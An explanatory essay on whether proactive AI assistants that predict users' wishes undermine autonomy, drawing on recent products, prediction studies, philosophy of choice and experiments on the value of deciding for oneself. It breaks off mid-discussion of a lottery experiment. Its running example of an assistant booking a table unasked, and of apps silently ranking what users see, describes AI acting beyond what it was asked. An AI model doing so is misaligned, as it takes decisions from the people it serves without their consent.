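# Does an assistant that anticipates what people want weaken their sense of autonomy?

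## What does it mean for an assistant to anticipate a wish?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, usually in response to requests in ordinary language. Until recently, the user nearly always started the exchange. Since 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other companies have released assistants that can also start it. These assistants anticipate a wish by predicting what a user will want from the user's messages, calendar and past conversations, and using that prediction before the user asks. This could save people time and spare them tedious decisions. Psychologists, philosophers and consumer researchers have examined in different ways whether anticipation also has drawbacks, even when the prediction is right. Most of that work predates such assistants.

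A man eats at the same Vietnamese restaurant most Fridays. At four o'clock one Friday, before he has thought about dinner, his assistant books his usual table for seven o'clock. Whether he has lost anything depends on accuracy, disclosure and initiative, which are easy to confuse.

Accuracy is how often the assistant's prediction matches what the user would have chosen, or what he would endorse. These are usually the same, but they differ if, for example, he would have gone to the restaurant out of habit despite having promised himself to spend less on eating out. The booking then matches his usual behaviour but goes against his wish to spend less, and a designer who counts only the bookings that users keep will score it as a success.

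Disclosure is whether he learns, or can see, that the assistant predicted his choice. The assistant might tell him that it reserved a table because he usually goes on Fridays. Or the app might list the Vietnamese place first among nearby restaurants, and he would never find out that the order was based on a prediction of what he would choose.

Initiative is about who starts. The assistant can wait until he asks for a table, or it can help without being asked. It can tell him that seven o'clock is free, offer to take it, and book nothing until he agrees. Or it can book the table first, as it did here, and leave him to cancel.

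Prediction, disclosure and initiative can in principle vary independently. An assistant can disclose a poor prediction, for example, or use a nearly perfect one to order a list without telling anyone. But an assistant that acts will usually reveal that it predicted something, as when the man finds a reservation he never made. Most studies vary only one of these features. Telling people that a computer predicted their choice changes disclosure but not initiative, while comparing a help button with a pop-up changes initiative, perhaps with no prediction involved. Neither result by itself carries over to the Friday booking, which involves all three features.

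Assistants that anticipate wishes are usually called "proactive", but the word is too broad to help much here. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a proposal for a workshop on human–computer interaction, complain that people apply it to simple reminders and content recommendations as well as to systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them. They add that users typically prefer to keep control, and at first favour low levels of proactivity, which can rise with familiarity. They cite a 2008 study for this, so it is only a reasonable starting guess about today's assistants.

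### What current assistants do unasked

ChatGPT Pulse is the mildest of the recent products, because it offers information and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes how the system goes through a user's chat history, saved memory and feedback each night, researches what seems relevant, and presents the results the next day as a set of cards. If the user connects a calendar, the cards may include a draft agenda for a meeting or a reminder to buy a birthday present. One student who tried Pulse before release was pleased with a card about train bookings for a stay in Taiwan, which was "several logical steps ahead" of where the conversation had stopped. OpenAI also found that many student testers began to see the use of Pulse only once they started telling it what they wanted to see, which is a small point in favour of asking users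 what they want.

Dots go further. These agents inside ChatGPT each have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. They first appeared on September 29, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and since late October some users have been getting unprompted text messages from theirs. By December they had reached ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, then offers to request a refund and starts the request only after the user approves. This fits a trade-press report, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026), according to which the research that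 dots do on their own between conversations can look at things but not change them. Users can also choose what a dot may do without asking, as OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains.

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). The Associated Press report *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that once a person has shared a goal, Muse helps to draw up a plan and then "advances the work on its own", which can mean filling out forms or negotiating for the user. The user has set the goal and leaves many of the steps to Muse, whereas the man in the Friday booking had not mentioned dinner at all. So "who started?" can have one answer for a goal and another for each step towards it.

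Anthropic's assistant is the most explicit about asking permission. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app that sends a short brief each morning, watches the user's connected apps during the day, messages only when something needs attention, and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. Yet Anthropic also advertises the app's judgment about what needs the user and what can wait. That judgment is a prediction of what the user would care about, and the app acts on it without asking. If it ranks an email as unimportant, it sends no message about it. The user can still check the inbox, but the product is meant to make that unnecessary. So even an assistant that never sends, buys or books anything without permission decides part of what the user will think about that day without asking them.

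The smallest and perhaps purest example of anticipating a wish is composer predictions, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, since October 2026. After the agent replies, a guess at the user's next message may appear in the message box. Pressing Tab accepts the guess but, as OpenAI points out, never sends it, so the user can still edit it. The feature illustrates accuracy, disclosure and initiative, since the user sees exactly what the program predicted they would write, and nothing happens until they agree.

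The big companies' assistants generally gather information and make suggestions without being asked, but mostly seek approval before they change anything outside the user's own account. The Friday booking goes slightly beyond that, though it may not for long. In *Profoundly Proactive*, an investor's opinion piece based on early use of Muse and dots, Siegler (2026) expects people to hand over certain tasks permanently for agents to do in the background, and reports that many early adopters already do. Siegler attributes much of the products' appeal to their unprompted suggestions, because people often ask for nothing when they can ask for anything. But suggestions that draw too visibly on what the assistant has stored about someone may strike them as "creepy" and drive them away. If so, part of the discomfort comes from seeing what the assistant knows, and a more accurate prediction could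 make it worse.

### How well can a program predict one person?

The more often an assistant guesses right, the more pressing all this becomes, and here the natural unit of measurement is less obvious than it looks. Suppose a program predicts someone's answers to a survey and gets 69 percent of them right. That sounds mediocre. But people do not answer the same survey the same way twice. If the person, asked again two weeks later, repeats only 81 percent of their own answers, then a predictor working from what they said the first time has little hope of doing much better than 81. So researchers divide the program's accuracy by the person's agreement with themselves:

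normalized accuracy = (share of answers the program gets right) ÷ (share of answers the person repeats)

A score of 1 would mean that the program predicts the person as well as their own earlier answers do.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed just over a thousand Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer the General Social Survey as each person. The model matched 69 percent of people's answers, and the people matched 81 percent of their own when they retook the survey, a ratio of 0.85. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, got a similar result with questionnaires instead of interviews. They asked about 2,000 people more than 500 questions over several waves and repeated some of them at the end. The simulated twins matched about 72 percent of the repeated answers and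 the people themselves about 82 percent, a ratio of roughly 0.88.

These numbers overstate how well the programs distinguish one person from another. Many survey questions have a popular answer, and a model that always gives it will often be right without telling anyone apart. When Park and colleagues gave the model only a person's demographic details, it still reached about 0.71. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, ran 19 studies on new questions and found that twins got about 75 percent of individual answers right, no better than profiles with demographics alone. The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers, which measures how well the program predicts who will answer higher or lower than others, was only about 0.2, even with the improvement from detailed personal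 data.

All three studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than today's, and an assistant with years of someone's email has more information than a questionnaire provides. The scores are therefore best read as a minimum. People's own consistency, the yardstick for those scores, is less likely to change, since better software does not affect it. A survey answer is also not the same as a choice on a Friday evening. OpenAI gives no accuracy rate in its announcement of Pulse and warns only that some suggestions will not be useful, such as tips for a project the user has already finished.

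In *Predicting Consumers' Choices in the Age of the Internet, AI, and Almost Perfect Tracking*, Gal and Simonson (2021) argue that better models and more data won't make it much easier to predict choices that are new to a person rather than habitual. People make such choices partly on information they encounter while deciding, such as a review they have just read, an option they did not know existed, or a friend's remark. Nobody can measure that information in advance, and having more of it online has, if anything, made prediction harder.

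By this argument, it is easy to predict that the man will want his usual table on a Friday, and hard to predict which new restaurant he would pick in a city he has never visited. Assistants would then anticipate best where people were hardly deliberating anyway. But an assistant that offers a restaurant at six o'clock is itself a source of last-minute information, a complication that Gal and Simonson wrote too early to address. If the man says yes, the assistant may have predicted his choice or produced it, and the record of accepted offers will look the same either way. A company therefore can't tell from its own logs how accurately the assistant predicts what people would have chosen without it. To find out, the company would need to withhold the offer from some users, or on some evenings, and see what they did.

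### Feeling autonomous and being autonomous

In this literature, "autonomy" has at least two meanings. The sense of autonomy is a person's feeling that their choices and actions are their own and freely made. Actual autonomy is the capacity and opportunity to form and act on one's own reasons, whether or not one feels it. The man choosing from his list of restaurants may feel free while the order of the list largely determines what he picks, or he may feel pushed around by a prediction that had no influence on him.

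Wertenbroch and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomy in consumer choice*, distinguish consumers' actual autonomy from their perceived autonomy. They define autonomy essentially as the ability to make and carry out decisions on one's own, free of outside influence imposed by other agents. Taken strictly, this definition poses a problem for every assistant that anticipates wishes, because an unrequested offer is an outside influence even when it is welcome. How serious the problem is depends largely on what counts as "imposed". An assistant imposes a little when it makes a booking that the user has to cancel, but hardly at all when it makes an offer that the user can easily ignore.

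Freedom from influence is also not enough for autonomy. *Sugar, Taxes, & Choice*, which takes up an argument by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, illustrates this with a shopper who always buys the same biscuits. A supermarket adds a hundred other brands, which makes the usual biscuits harder to find, but the shopper keeps buying them out of habit. Nobody interferes with the choice, yet the extra options don't make the shopper any more autonomous. The Friday diner seems similar. If he goes to the same restaurant without thinking, an assistant that books it for him may be replacing very little autonomous choice.

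Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is psychology's main account of why any of this should matter to people. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs and do better when they meet them. *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents* defines autonomy as choosing and acting by one's own volition, without coercion; competence as dealing effectively with one's surroundings; and relatedness as mutual respect and connection with other people. Autonomy in this theory means endorsing what one does, whether or not one does it alone. *Experiential purchases and feeling autonomous* describes it as feeling that one is the origin of one's actions and that one's choices fit the core values of the self. A person can therefore be fully autonomous when gladly letting a friend order for both of them, and may lack autonomy even when cooking alone every night,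 if the motive is guilt.

Applications of the theory to AI sometimes overlook what its definition of autonomy implies. *Exploring the role of AI algorithmic agents* argues that an algorithm with a high degree of autonomy in deciding can deprive consumers of theirs, but that does not follow from the definition. If the man endorses the booking, and endorses having an assistant that makes such bookings, the theory gives no immediate reason to think his need for autonomy has suffered. His need for competence might have, if he liked keeping his own affairs in order. *Consumer Autonomy in Generative AI Services* takes a related view, defining perceived autonomy as the perception that one keeps the final authority over a decision, which does not require independence from every influence. An assistant that offers can leave that perception intact fairly easily, but one that acts can do so only if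 the person believes they could have stopped it, or still can.

### Why easier choices might still alienate people

André, Carmon and colleagues (2017) gave the fullest early statement of the worry in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They were writing about recommendation systems, thermostats that learn a household's habits, and self-driving cars, but their argument applies at least as well to a dot or a Duet.

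André and colleagues grant that choosing takes search, effort and unpleasant trade-offs, that prediction removes much of this, and that the result may often match a person's preferences more closely than the person's own choice would have. Their worry is that people get something out of choosing besides the thing chosen. The psychologist Joseph Nuttin called part of this "causality pleasure", the enjoyment of having made an event happen, whatever one thinks of the event. Deci and Ryan traced it to the needs for competence and autonomy. If an assistant takes over the choosing, the person may get a better outcome but miss that pleasure. André and colleagues argue that if the person also feels deprived of control, the benefits can backfire. The person may then be more alienated from their own ability to choose, despite being better served, and experience reactance, the motivation to restore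 a freedom that one feels is under threat.

Whether an assistant that anticipates wishes weakens people's sense of autonomy depends on what produces that sense. André and colleagues set out two accounts. In the first, people feel autonomous when their own thoughts and desires seem to cause what happens and nothing restricts them. In the second, the feeling comes mainly from decisions that involve a struggle between now and later or between oneself and others, because people notice that they are deciding only when they face such a struggle. On the causal account, a maker of self-driving cars should let passengers take the wheel or adjust the driving style. On the struggle account, it might do better to present giving up the wheel as a moral choice that makes the roads safer.

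The accounts also disagree about the dinner booking. If a sense of autonomy requires a thought before the act, then four o'clock, before the man had thought of dinner, was the worst possible time to book, and asking him first would prevent most of the harm. If it requires a struggle, booking his usual table does no harm, because he was never torn about it. The harm would start if an assistant decided whether he should work late or visit his mother. When André and colleagues wrote, no experiment had tested the accounts against each other.

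A separate strand of their argument concerns actual autonomy and applies even if no one feels bad. People have metapreferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. For example, a smoker may want cigarettes but wish not to want them. A system that learns from past purchases detects the desire for cigarettes but may miss the wish to be free of it. It may also let people skip the deliberation that would have shown them what they think. And since tastes keep changing through adulthood, a system that keeps offering more of the same could slow that change. Even when a prediction matches what a person would do, these are reasons to doubt that it is accurate in the fuller sense of matching what they would endorse.

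André and colleagues fairly describe their paper as a "speculative review article". The findings they collect come mostly from settings without predictive technology, such as nursing homes, a jam stand and hospital wards. Applying those findings to personal assistants is conjecture, which they offer as a research programme. They expect the effect to vary with culture, with trust in whoever does the choosing, and with how closely a choice touches a person's identity; people might happily let an algorithm choose their films but not their church or partner. They also suggest that people might have widely adopted recommendation systems, with so little complaint about lost autonomy, because they don't fully grasp what is at stake. That may be true, but if complaints count as evidence of a loss and silence counts as evidence that people haven't noticed one, nothing users do could count against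 the claim. Testing it would require a measure of autonomy other than users' reactions.

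## If the assistant picks what I would have picked, what have I lost?

André and colleagues worried that people get something from choosing besides the thing they choose. One way to look for it is to suppose that the assistant that books the Friday table always picks the restaurant, hour and table the man would have picked. No assistant is this good, but the assumption rules out complaints about mistakes, so any remaining complaint must be about his not making the choice himself.

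The most useful list of what a person might still lose comes from *The Significance of Choice*, lectures that the American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave in 1986. Scanlon mainly wanted to know why it matters, for blame and for justice, that people chose what happened to them. Part of his answer is that people often have good reason to want outcomes to depend on their own responses, and he describes three kinds of reason.

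Choosing from a menu helps a diner get food he likes, because his response to the menu is usually a good guide to what he will enjoy. Scanlon calls this the "predictive" or "instrumental" value of choice. Choice has "demonstrative" value when the outcome shows something about the chooser, such as taste, memory or affection. It has "symbolic" value where people normally decide for themselves, because someone who doesn't get to decide appears less than competent. Scanlon allows that these values can overlap and that there may be others.

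Scanlon later renamed the demonstrative value. It is "representative" in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), as reported in Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), and "representational" in Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). Both later versions also drop "predictive" and keep only "instrumental", which is broader because a choice can serve ends other than getting what one will like. The original labels suit this subject better because the assistant offers prediction.

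### What a better predictor replaces

Predictive value is the easiest to lose without regret. Scanlon describes it as conditional, because a diner's response to a menu is a poor guide to what he will enjoy if he is drunk or too eager to impress his companions with his French. It is also relative, because it depends on how reliable the alternatives are. In an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, the diner may be more likely to enjoy his meal if one of them orders it. If an assistant can predict what he will enjoy as well as he can, he no longer has a predictive reason to choose for himself, and if it can predict better, he has a predictive reason to let it choose.

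However, Scanlon's standard is whether the diner likes the food when it comes, and an assistant that copies the diner's choices perfectly will copy his bad ones too. To get him better dinners, it must sometimes pick something he would not have picked, and he may well want a say in that.

### Detergent and an anniversary present

When an assistant reorders a household's usual detergent before it runs out, the household loses only a chore. Choosing has no predictive value here, because the assistant probably knows better than anyone in the house when the bottle will be empty. It has almost no demonstrative value either, since most people don't express much through their detergent. Someone who buys a plant-based brand out of conviction might object, but they expressed that conviction when they first chose the brand, and a repeat order keeps to that choice. Choosing also has no symbolic value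 in this case, since nobody thinks less of an adult who has detergent on subscription.

Scanlon's own example, the anniversary present, is a different case. Choosing it himself has little predictive value, since, as he points out, his wife had better choose it if the only aim is to please her. He wants to choose it because the present will then show how much the occasion matters to him, how well he remembers what she likes, and some imagination and skill in finding it. His choosing may also have symbolic value, because if people expect a husband to choose the present himself, one who leaves it to software may look inadequate, including to himself.

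Scanlon had no reason in 1986 to consider an assistant that buys the same scarf the husband would have bought. That scarf still reflects him, because the assistant worked from his taste and what he knows about his wife, and would have bought something else for a different husband. But it can't reflect time and thought devoted to this anniversary, because he devoted none. So a perfectly predicted choice keeps some of its demonstrative value, and how much depends on what the choice was meant to show. Much of the point of a present is the trouble taken, but a picture for his own wall may be mostly about taste, so a predicted picture might do fairly well.

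The same split appears when people would rather not choose at all. Scanlon mentions Sophie, the fictional mother whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. He argues that it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because the result could not then have represented greater love for one child. That holds if the guard had tossed a coin. But if the guard had perfectly predicted her choice, she would have been spared the act of choosing, and the result would still have shown something terrible about whom she loved more.

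Some experimental evidence supports treating the scarf and the detergent differently. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022), a review of consumer research, describes a study in which some participants chose an option and others had the same option imposed on them. The choosers were more satisfied than the others when the experimenters framed the choice as hedonic, meaning a matter of enjoyment or taste, but not when they framed it as utilitarian, meaning a means to some further goal. In an earlier study in the same review, choosing raised satisfaction only if participants had enough information to tell the options apart in quality, and most people choosing among forty detergents don't. Both studies come close to the limiting case because they hold the outcome constant. But the experimenters imposed options without predicting what participants wanted, so the people who didn't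 choose had no reason to think that the option reflected them.

Choosing a detergent can still matter a good deal to some people. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, a paper on medical ethics, applies Scanlon's idea of symbolic value to patients, especially those whose standing is in doubt, such as teenagers who want to be seen as competent and older people whose abilities are declining. He argues that even offering help with a decision can demean people if only some are thought to need it. A reordering feature that every customer gets doesn't single anyone out as needing help. But if a son switches it on for his mother because he thinks she can no longer keep track, she may mind very much, even though the same bottle arrives on the same day.

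Symbolic value therefore depends heavily on what people around the chooser normally do for themselves, so it could fade as assistants spread. If most people let software book their dinners, a man whose assistant books his will have no reason to feel slighted. The value of putting effort into a present would probably fade less, and might even rise if fewer people made the effort.

### Why care about more than the result?

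In traditional rational choice theory, a set of options is worth as much as the best option in it, so a user loses nothing when a perfect predictor chooses for them. In *The Value of Choice*, an experiment on what people will pay to choose, Grüner and Rohde (2022) contrast this view with the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is having different options, and the process aspect concerns choosing itself and the rules under which people choose. If the man can easily cancel the Friday booking, he can still eat elsewhere, so his opportunities are much as before, but the process by which he got a table has changed.

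Stephen Wall's *Autonomy and Options* uses another of Sen's ideas to describe a case very close to the perfect predictor. Wall imagines a person who has few or no significant options but always gets what they would have chosen, *because* they would have chosen it. Their life fits their values, but they have no control over it. Wall argues that anyone who finds such a life lacking must think that living on one's own terms takes more than being satisfied with how one lives.

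Wall also describes the reverse case, in which someone deliberates, picks the option that seems best, and later learns that it was the only one available. This person felt free and did, in a sense, choose, but on finding out would judge that the choice had lacked something. With the Friday booking, the man has alternatives but never considers them. Wall's case is as if he had compared several restaurants without knowing that all but one were full. People seem to want both to deliberate and to have alternatives.

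Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known case of this kind. It would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had done them. That shows that people care about more than experience, but it doesn't quite show that they care about more than results, since nothing in the tank really happens, whereas the man's dinner is real. Nozick's less famous "result machine" fits better, because it would produce in the world whatever results its owner would have produced. Nozick objected that machines of this sort would live people's lives for them.

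All these cases rely on the reader's sense that something is missing. A person can reply without contradiction that a life matching their values is all they ever wanted. Wall's case also concerns an entire life without control, and he treats autonomy as a pattern that extends over years, so losing control of one dinner does little to it.

John Stuart Mill gives a reason to care. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He also considers something like the perfect predictor. He concedes that someone might be guided onto a good path without using these faculties, but asks what that person would be worth as a human being.

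The first argument is that the user loses practice at making decisions, even if the assistant predicts them perfectly. That loss may be small for something the user does by habit every Friday, though, since Mill thought that a person who acts merely from custom makes no choice. The second argument is that it is better to be someone who runs their own life, even if the life is no better run. This is harder to assess. It will persuade people who already share Mill's ideal of character, and it is more about what makes a life admirable than about what a particular user loses when an assistant books a table.

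Thomas Hurka's *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) argues that choice is valuable in itself. For Hurka, being an agent involves being able to reject options as well as take them. A man who picks one restaurant out of ten has determined where he will eat and also nine places where he won't. If the assistant books the same restaurant, he eats the same meal but has turned nothing down. This explains how the person can have done less even when the outcome is identical. But taken at face value, the argument also makes choosing one detergent out of forty very valuable, because the shopper rejects thirty-nine brands. The argument needs a way to tell which rejections matter. The natural candidates are the ones that show something about the person, which leads back to Scanlon's demonstrative value.

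More choosing isn't always better, either. Gerald Dworkin's 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* argues against the assumption that an extra option can't leave anyone worse off. The reasoning behind that assumption, according to course notes from Pomona College, is that nobody has to take the extra option. Another set of Pomona notes discusses one of Dworkin's cases, prenatal testing. Tests and legal abortion have given parents much more choice about whether to have a child with Down's syndrome. Parents who would once have accepted what happened now have to decide, and even doing nothing has become a decision.

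An assistant creates a small choice whenever it makes an offer. Suppose it asks a man whether to send flowers to his sister, who has just moved house. He hadn't thought of flowers, but now he must either send them or decline to. Asking first preserves his choice, but it also creates choices, some of which he would rather not have had.

### Doesn't everyone delegate?

The strongest reply to all of this is that people constantly hand over choices without becoming less autonomous. One spouse plans the holidays, a secretary books the flights, and a doctor picks between two nearly identical antibiotics. Once a patient agrees to an operation, the surgeon does not need approval for each cut. In all these cases, people chose to leave the decisions to someone else and can usually take them back.

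In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) treats delegation as one of several strategies, along with rules and routines, that people adopt in advance to avoid deciding case by case. He recommends choosing among them by trying to limit the combined burden of deciding and harm from errors, but warns that no single scale measures both. Delegation usually shifts the burden of deciding onto someone else. An assistant largely removes that drawback, since no friend or secretary has to do the work. If it is also accurate, Sunstein's approach gives people more reason to delegate than ever.

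The reply also deals with much of the symbolic value. Walker argues that this value lies in having the opportunity to choose, whether or not one takes it. A patient may be demeaned if his doctors never ask him about his treatment, but not if he tells his adult daughter to decide for him. Botti and colleagues similarly expect people to keep a sense of control when they freely hand a choice to someone who has their interests at heart, though this is a theoretical expectation, not a finding.

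A person can keep their autonomy and still lose something. A husband who freely tells his secretary to buy the anniversary present every year is as autonomous as before, but he hasn't chosen the present. Sunstein notes that people sometimes want responsibility for a decision even when others would make it better. A free choice to delegate also doesn't always preserve autonomy. Wall counts a life as autonomous only if the person keeps shaping it, not if they chose it once and can no longer change it. A standing instruction about Friday dinners doesn't threaten that kind of autonomy, but an instruction to run everything from now on, with no way to revoke it, would.

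The reply is weaker still when nobody delegated anything. Suppose a neighbour who has noticed the man's habits books the table in his name. Even if the guess is perfect, the man is entitled to ask what business it was of the neighbour's. He would not ask his secretary that, even if the secretary guessed right less often. The secretary has authority to book because the man gave it, and guessing accurately does not give the neighbour the same authority.

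Most cases with assistants fall somewhere between the secretary and the neighbour. The man installed the assistant and accepted its terms, perhaps without reading them. Scanlon begins his 2013 essay with almost this situation: someone in a hurry clicks "Agree" on a software update and later wonders whether he has signed over half his income to Bill Gates. Scanlon answers that what matters most is whether the person *had* a choice under good enough conditions, not whether he consciously made one. Whether the conditions were good enough depends on what he should reasonably have understood, how much was at stake, and how much of a burden it would have been for others to protect him better. For example, if a gym that is closing tells its members to empty their lockers by April 1, it may give away the shoes of a member who forgot.

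By this test, an assistant could sometimes act without prior consent if it gave clear notice and left time to cancel. But the gym had to clear its lockers, while the assistant had no comparable need to book at four o'clock and could have asked first. The best excuse for not asking is Dworkin's point that questions are themselves a burden. That excuse is good when the assistant is ordering the fortieth bottle of detergent, but much weaker for the first Friday booking, when a single question could have settled all the later bookings.

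None of this helps with predictions the man doesn't know about, such as the one that determines the order of his restaurant list. He never delegated that task, and he can't take it back without knowing that the app does it.

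## How much do people value choosing for themselves?

Scanlon's reasons for wanting to choose don't show how strong or how common the wish is. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out, usually by comparing people who chose something with people who got it without choosing, or by measuring how much money people give up to keep a choice. The results conflict even on whether people prefer to choose, since people pay to choose in some experiments and pay a little to avoid choosing in others.

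### Does choosing make people keener?

Much of the evidence is about motivation. In 1978 Miron Zuckerman and colleagues let some participants pick three puzzles out of six and assigned three puzzles to the others. When everyone later had free time, those who had chosen spent more of it on puzzles. Psychologists call the desire to do something for its own sake intrinsic motivation, and often measure it by how long people continue a task when nobody requires it.

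Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, combined 41 studies of this kind. On average, having a choice raised intrinsic motivation by 0.30 or 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. With an effect of 0.30, the typical chooser is more motivated than about 62 percent of the people who had no choice, compared with 50 percent if choice had no effect. This is probably an overestimate. The published studies found an average effect of 0.41 and the unpublished ones only 0.20, which suggests that researchers didn't publish some disappointing results. When Patall and colleagues included estimates of the missing results, the average effect shrank by about a third. Choosers also felt more competent, by 0.59 standard deviations, but they didn't clearly learn more.

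The kind of choice seems to matter more than its importance. Letting people choose something incidental, such as the name of their character in a maths game or the music in an aerobics class, raised motivation by 0.59. Letting them choose between whole activities raised it by only 0.16, though the gap is clear under only one of the two statistical models. If choosing helped only because people ended up with what they liked, choosing between activities should have had the larger effect, since most people presumably care more about what they are doing than about what their character is called. So the act of choosing may itself be motivating. But if trivial choices are enough to make people feel involved, an assistant could take over the important decisions and leave users only the trivial ones without many of them complaining.

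In about half of these studies, the experimenters gave each person in the no-choice group whatever some member of the choice group had picked. Both groups then did the same tasks, but only the choosers did the tasks they themselves preferred. Part of the benefit of choosing may therefore come from a better match between person and task, which an assistant that predicts accurately would also provide. The studies lack a comparison with people who were given exactly what they would have picked.

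Motivation is also a slightly odd measure for choices such as where to have dinner. It could matter a great deal whether people choose their own exercise programme, because they then have to do the exercises, but eating at a restaurant they like takes little motivation.

### Taking the path with an extra choice

A more direct test lets people decide whether to choose when choosing can't improve their expected outcome. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) offered participants two paths to a monetary outcome, one direct and one that included a second choice. Chance determined the outcome, but participants still took the path with the second choice more often. They also liked cues that signaled a choice more than cues that signaled none, and while they waited for a choice, activity rose in corticostriatal regions, brain circuits that help process rewards. The preference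 may be fragile, however. Grüner and Rohde report that it disappeared in a later experiment by Leotti and Delgado, in which people could lose money as well as gain it.

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, used a similar design but varied how much reward participants would give up by choosing for themselves. In each round, a participant first picked either a "free" or a "forced" option. The free option let the participant choose between two abstract images. In the forced option, the computer marked one image, and the participant had to press the key for it. Each image had a fixed probability of producing a reward, and participants had learned these probabilities in a training phase.

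When the best free image was exactly as good as the forced one, the 58 participants took the free option 64 percent of the time. One version of the experiment closely resembles the perfect predictor. One of the free images always produced a reward and the other never did, while in the forced option the computer always marked an image that produced one. Participants knew which free image to pick and almost always picked it, but they could gain nothing by choosing for themselves, and they made a few mistakes. They still preferred to choose about two thirds of the time.

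A second experiment, with 36 participants, measured how much people valued choosing freely. The best free image produced a reward 75 percent of the time throughout, while the forced image's reward rate rose from 75 to 85 and then 95 percent. As it rose, the share of free choices fell from 68 to 49 and then 39 percent. Munuera and colleagues estimate that people were indifferent between the two options when the forced one produced rewards about 88 percent of the time, or 17 percent more often than the best free image.

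Participants gave up less than it seems, because the rewards were pictures of a euro sign. They received a flat fee, with a bonus for doing the task correctly, so a missed reward cost them little or no money. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that large enough direct payments would eliminate the preference for choosing in most people.

A second problem is that the forced option was a command. Participants had to press the key the computer pointed to, because no other key worked. This is closer to obeying than to having an assistant do something for you, such as book a table.

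### Paying to stay in charge

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, gave participants the right to make a decision that affected their own pay and let them hand that right to another participant. Each person stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in for them to hand over the decision. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive.

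Bartling and colleagues then turned each alternative into a lottery with the same chances and payoffs but nobody in charge, and measured what each lottery was worth to the same person. The two would be worth the same to someone who cared only about money and risk. On average, the lottery that matched giving the decision away was worth about 17 percent more, which is how much extra people had demanded before they would give up the decision. The large majority valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

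Owens, Grossman and Fackler found a smaller premium in *The Control Premium* (2014). Their participants could bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given their beliefs about who would be right, participants would have bet on themselves 56 percent of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 65 percent of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot also found that people delegated less than was best for them financially, whether they stood to gain or lose money. The researchers had asked participants how good they thought they were, so they could rule out overconfidence as the explanation. Participants also seemed to know that keeping control was costing them money.

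It is less clear why people value choosing for themselves. Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate the motives in a laboratory experiment and found that a dislike of others interfering in one's outcomes mattered more than a wish for freedom or power. In experiments in France and Japan, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, found that only self-reliance mattered significantly, not independence from others or power.

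These findings are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for assistants. If people dislike interference by other people, they may not mind software, unless they see the company behind it as interfering. But if they want to rely on themselves, it makes little difference whether a colleague or a program takes over.

### Paying not to choose

Grüner and Rohde got the opposite result from a much larger and more varied group, nearly 4,000 members of a German survey panel. They asked each person to pick one of three coin tosses:

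| Lottery | One side pays | Other side pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €9 | €11 | €10 |
| B | €7 | €14 | €10.50 |
| C | €5 | €17 | €11 |

Lottery A is the safest, and lottery C is the riskiest but has the highest average payoff, so the right choice depends on how a person feels about risk. The researchers randomly selected 750 participants and paid them whatever their chosen lottery produced.

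In the one-stage version, participants saw all three lotteries and picked one. In the two-stage version, they first chose between a single lottery, say A, and the pair of B and C. Only those who chose the pair had to choose again, between B and C. Participants saw all three lotteries from the start, and each lottery was in turn the single one. The two versions therefore offered the same options and differed only in whether one of those options spared people a further choice.

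Someone who cares only about the lotteries should pick A equally often in both versions. Someone who enjoys choosing should avoid the single lottery, and someone who dislikes choosing should favour it. Overall, 24 percent of participants picked the first lottery on the list in the one-stage version, and 38 percent picked the single lottery in the two-stage version. The largest increase was for lottery B, from 20 to 40 percent.

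To turn this into money, Grüner and Rohde assumed that people treat the payoffs of the single lottery as slightly larger or smaller than they are:

felt payoff of the single lottery = (1 − v) × actual payoff

Here v is the value of choosing. If v is 0.05, a lottery without a further choice feels 5 percent less valuable, while a negative v means such a lottery feels more valuable. The researchers estimated people's attitudes to risk from the one-stage version, then found the values of v that best explained the shift towards the single lottery in the two-stage version.

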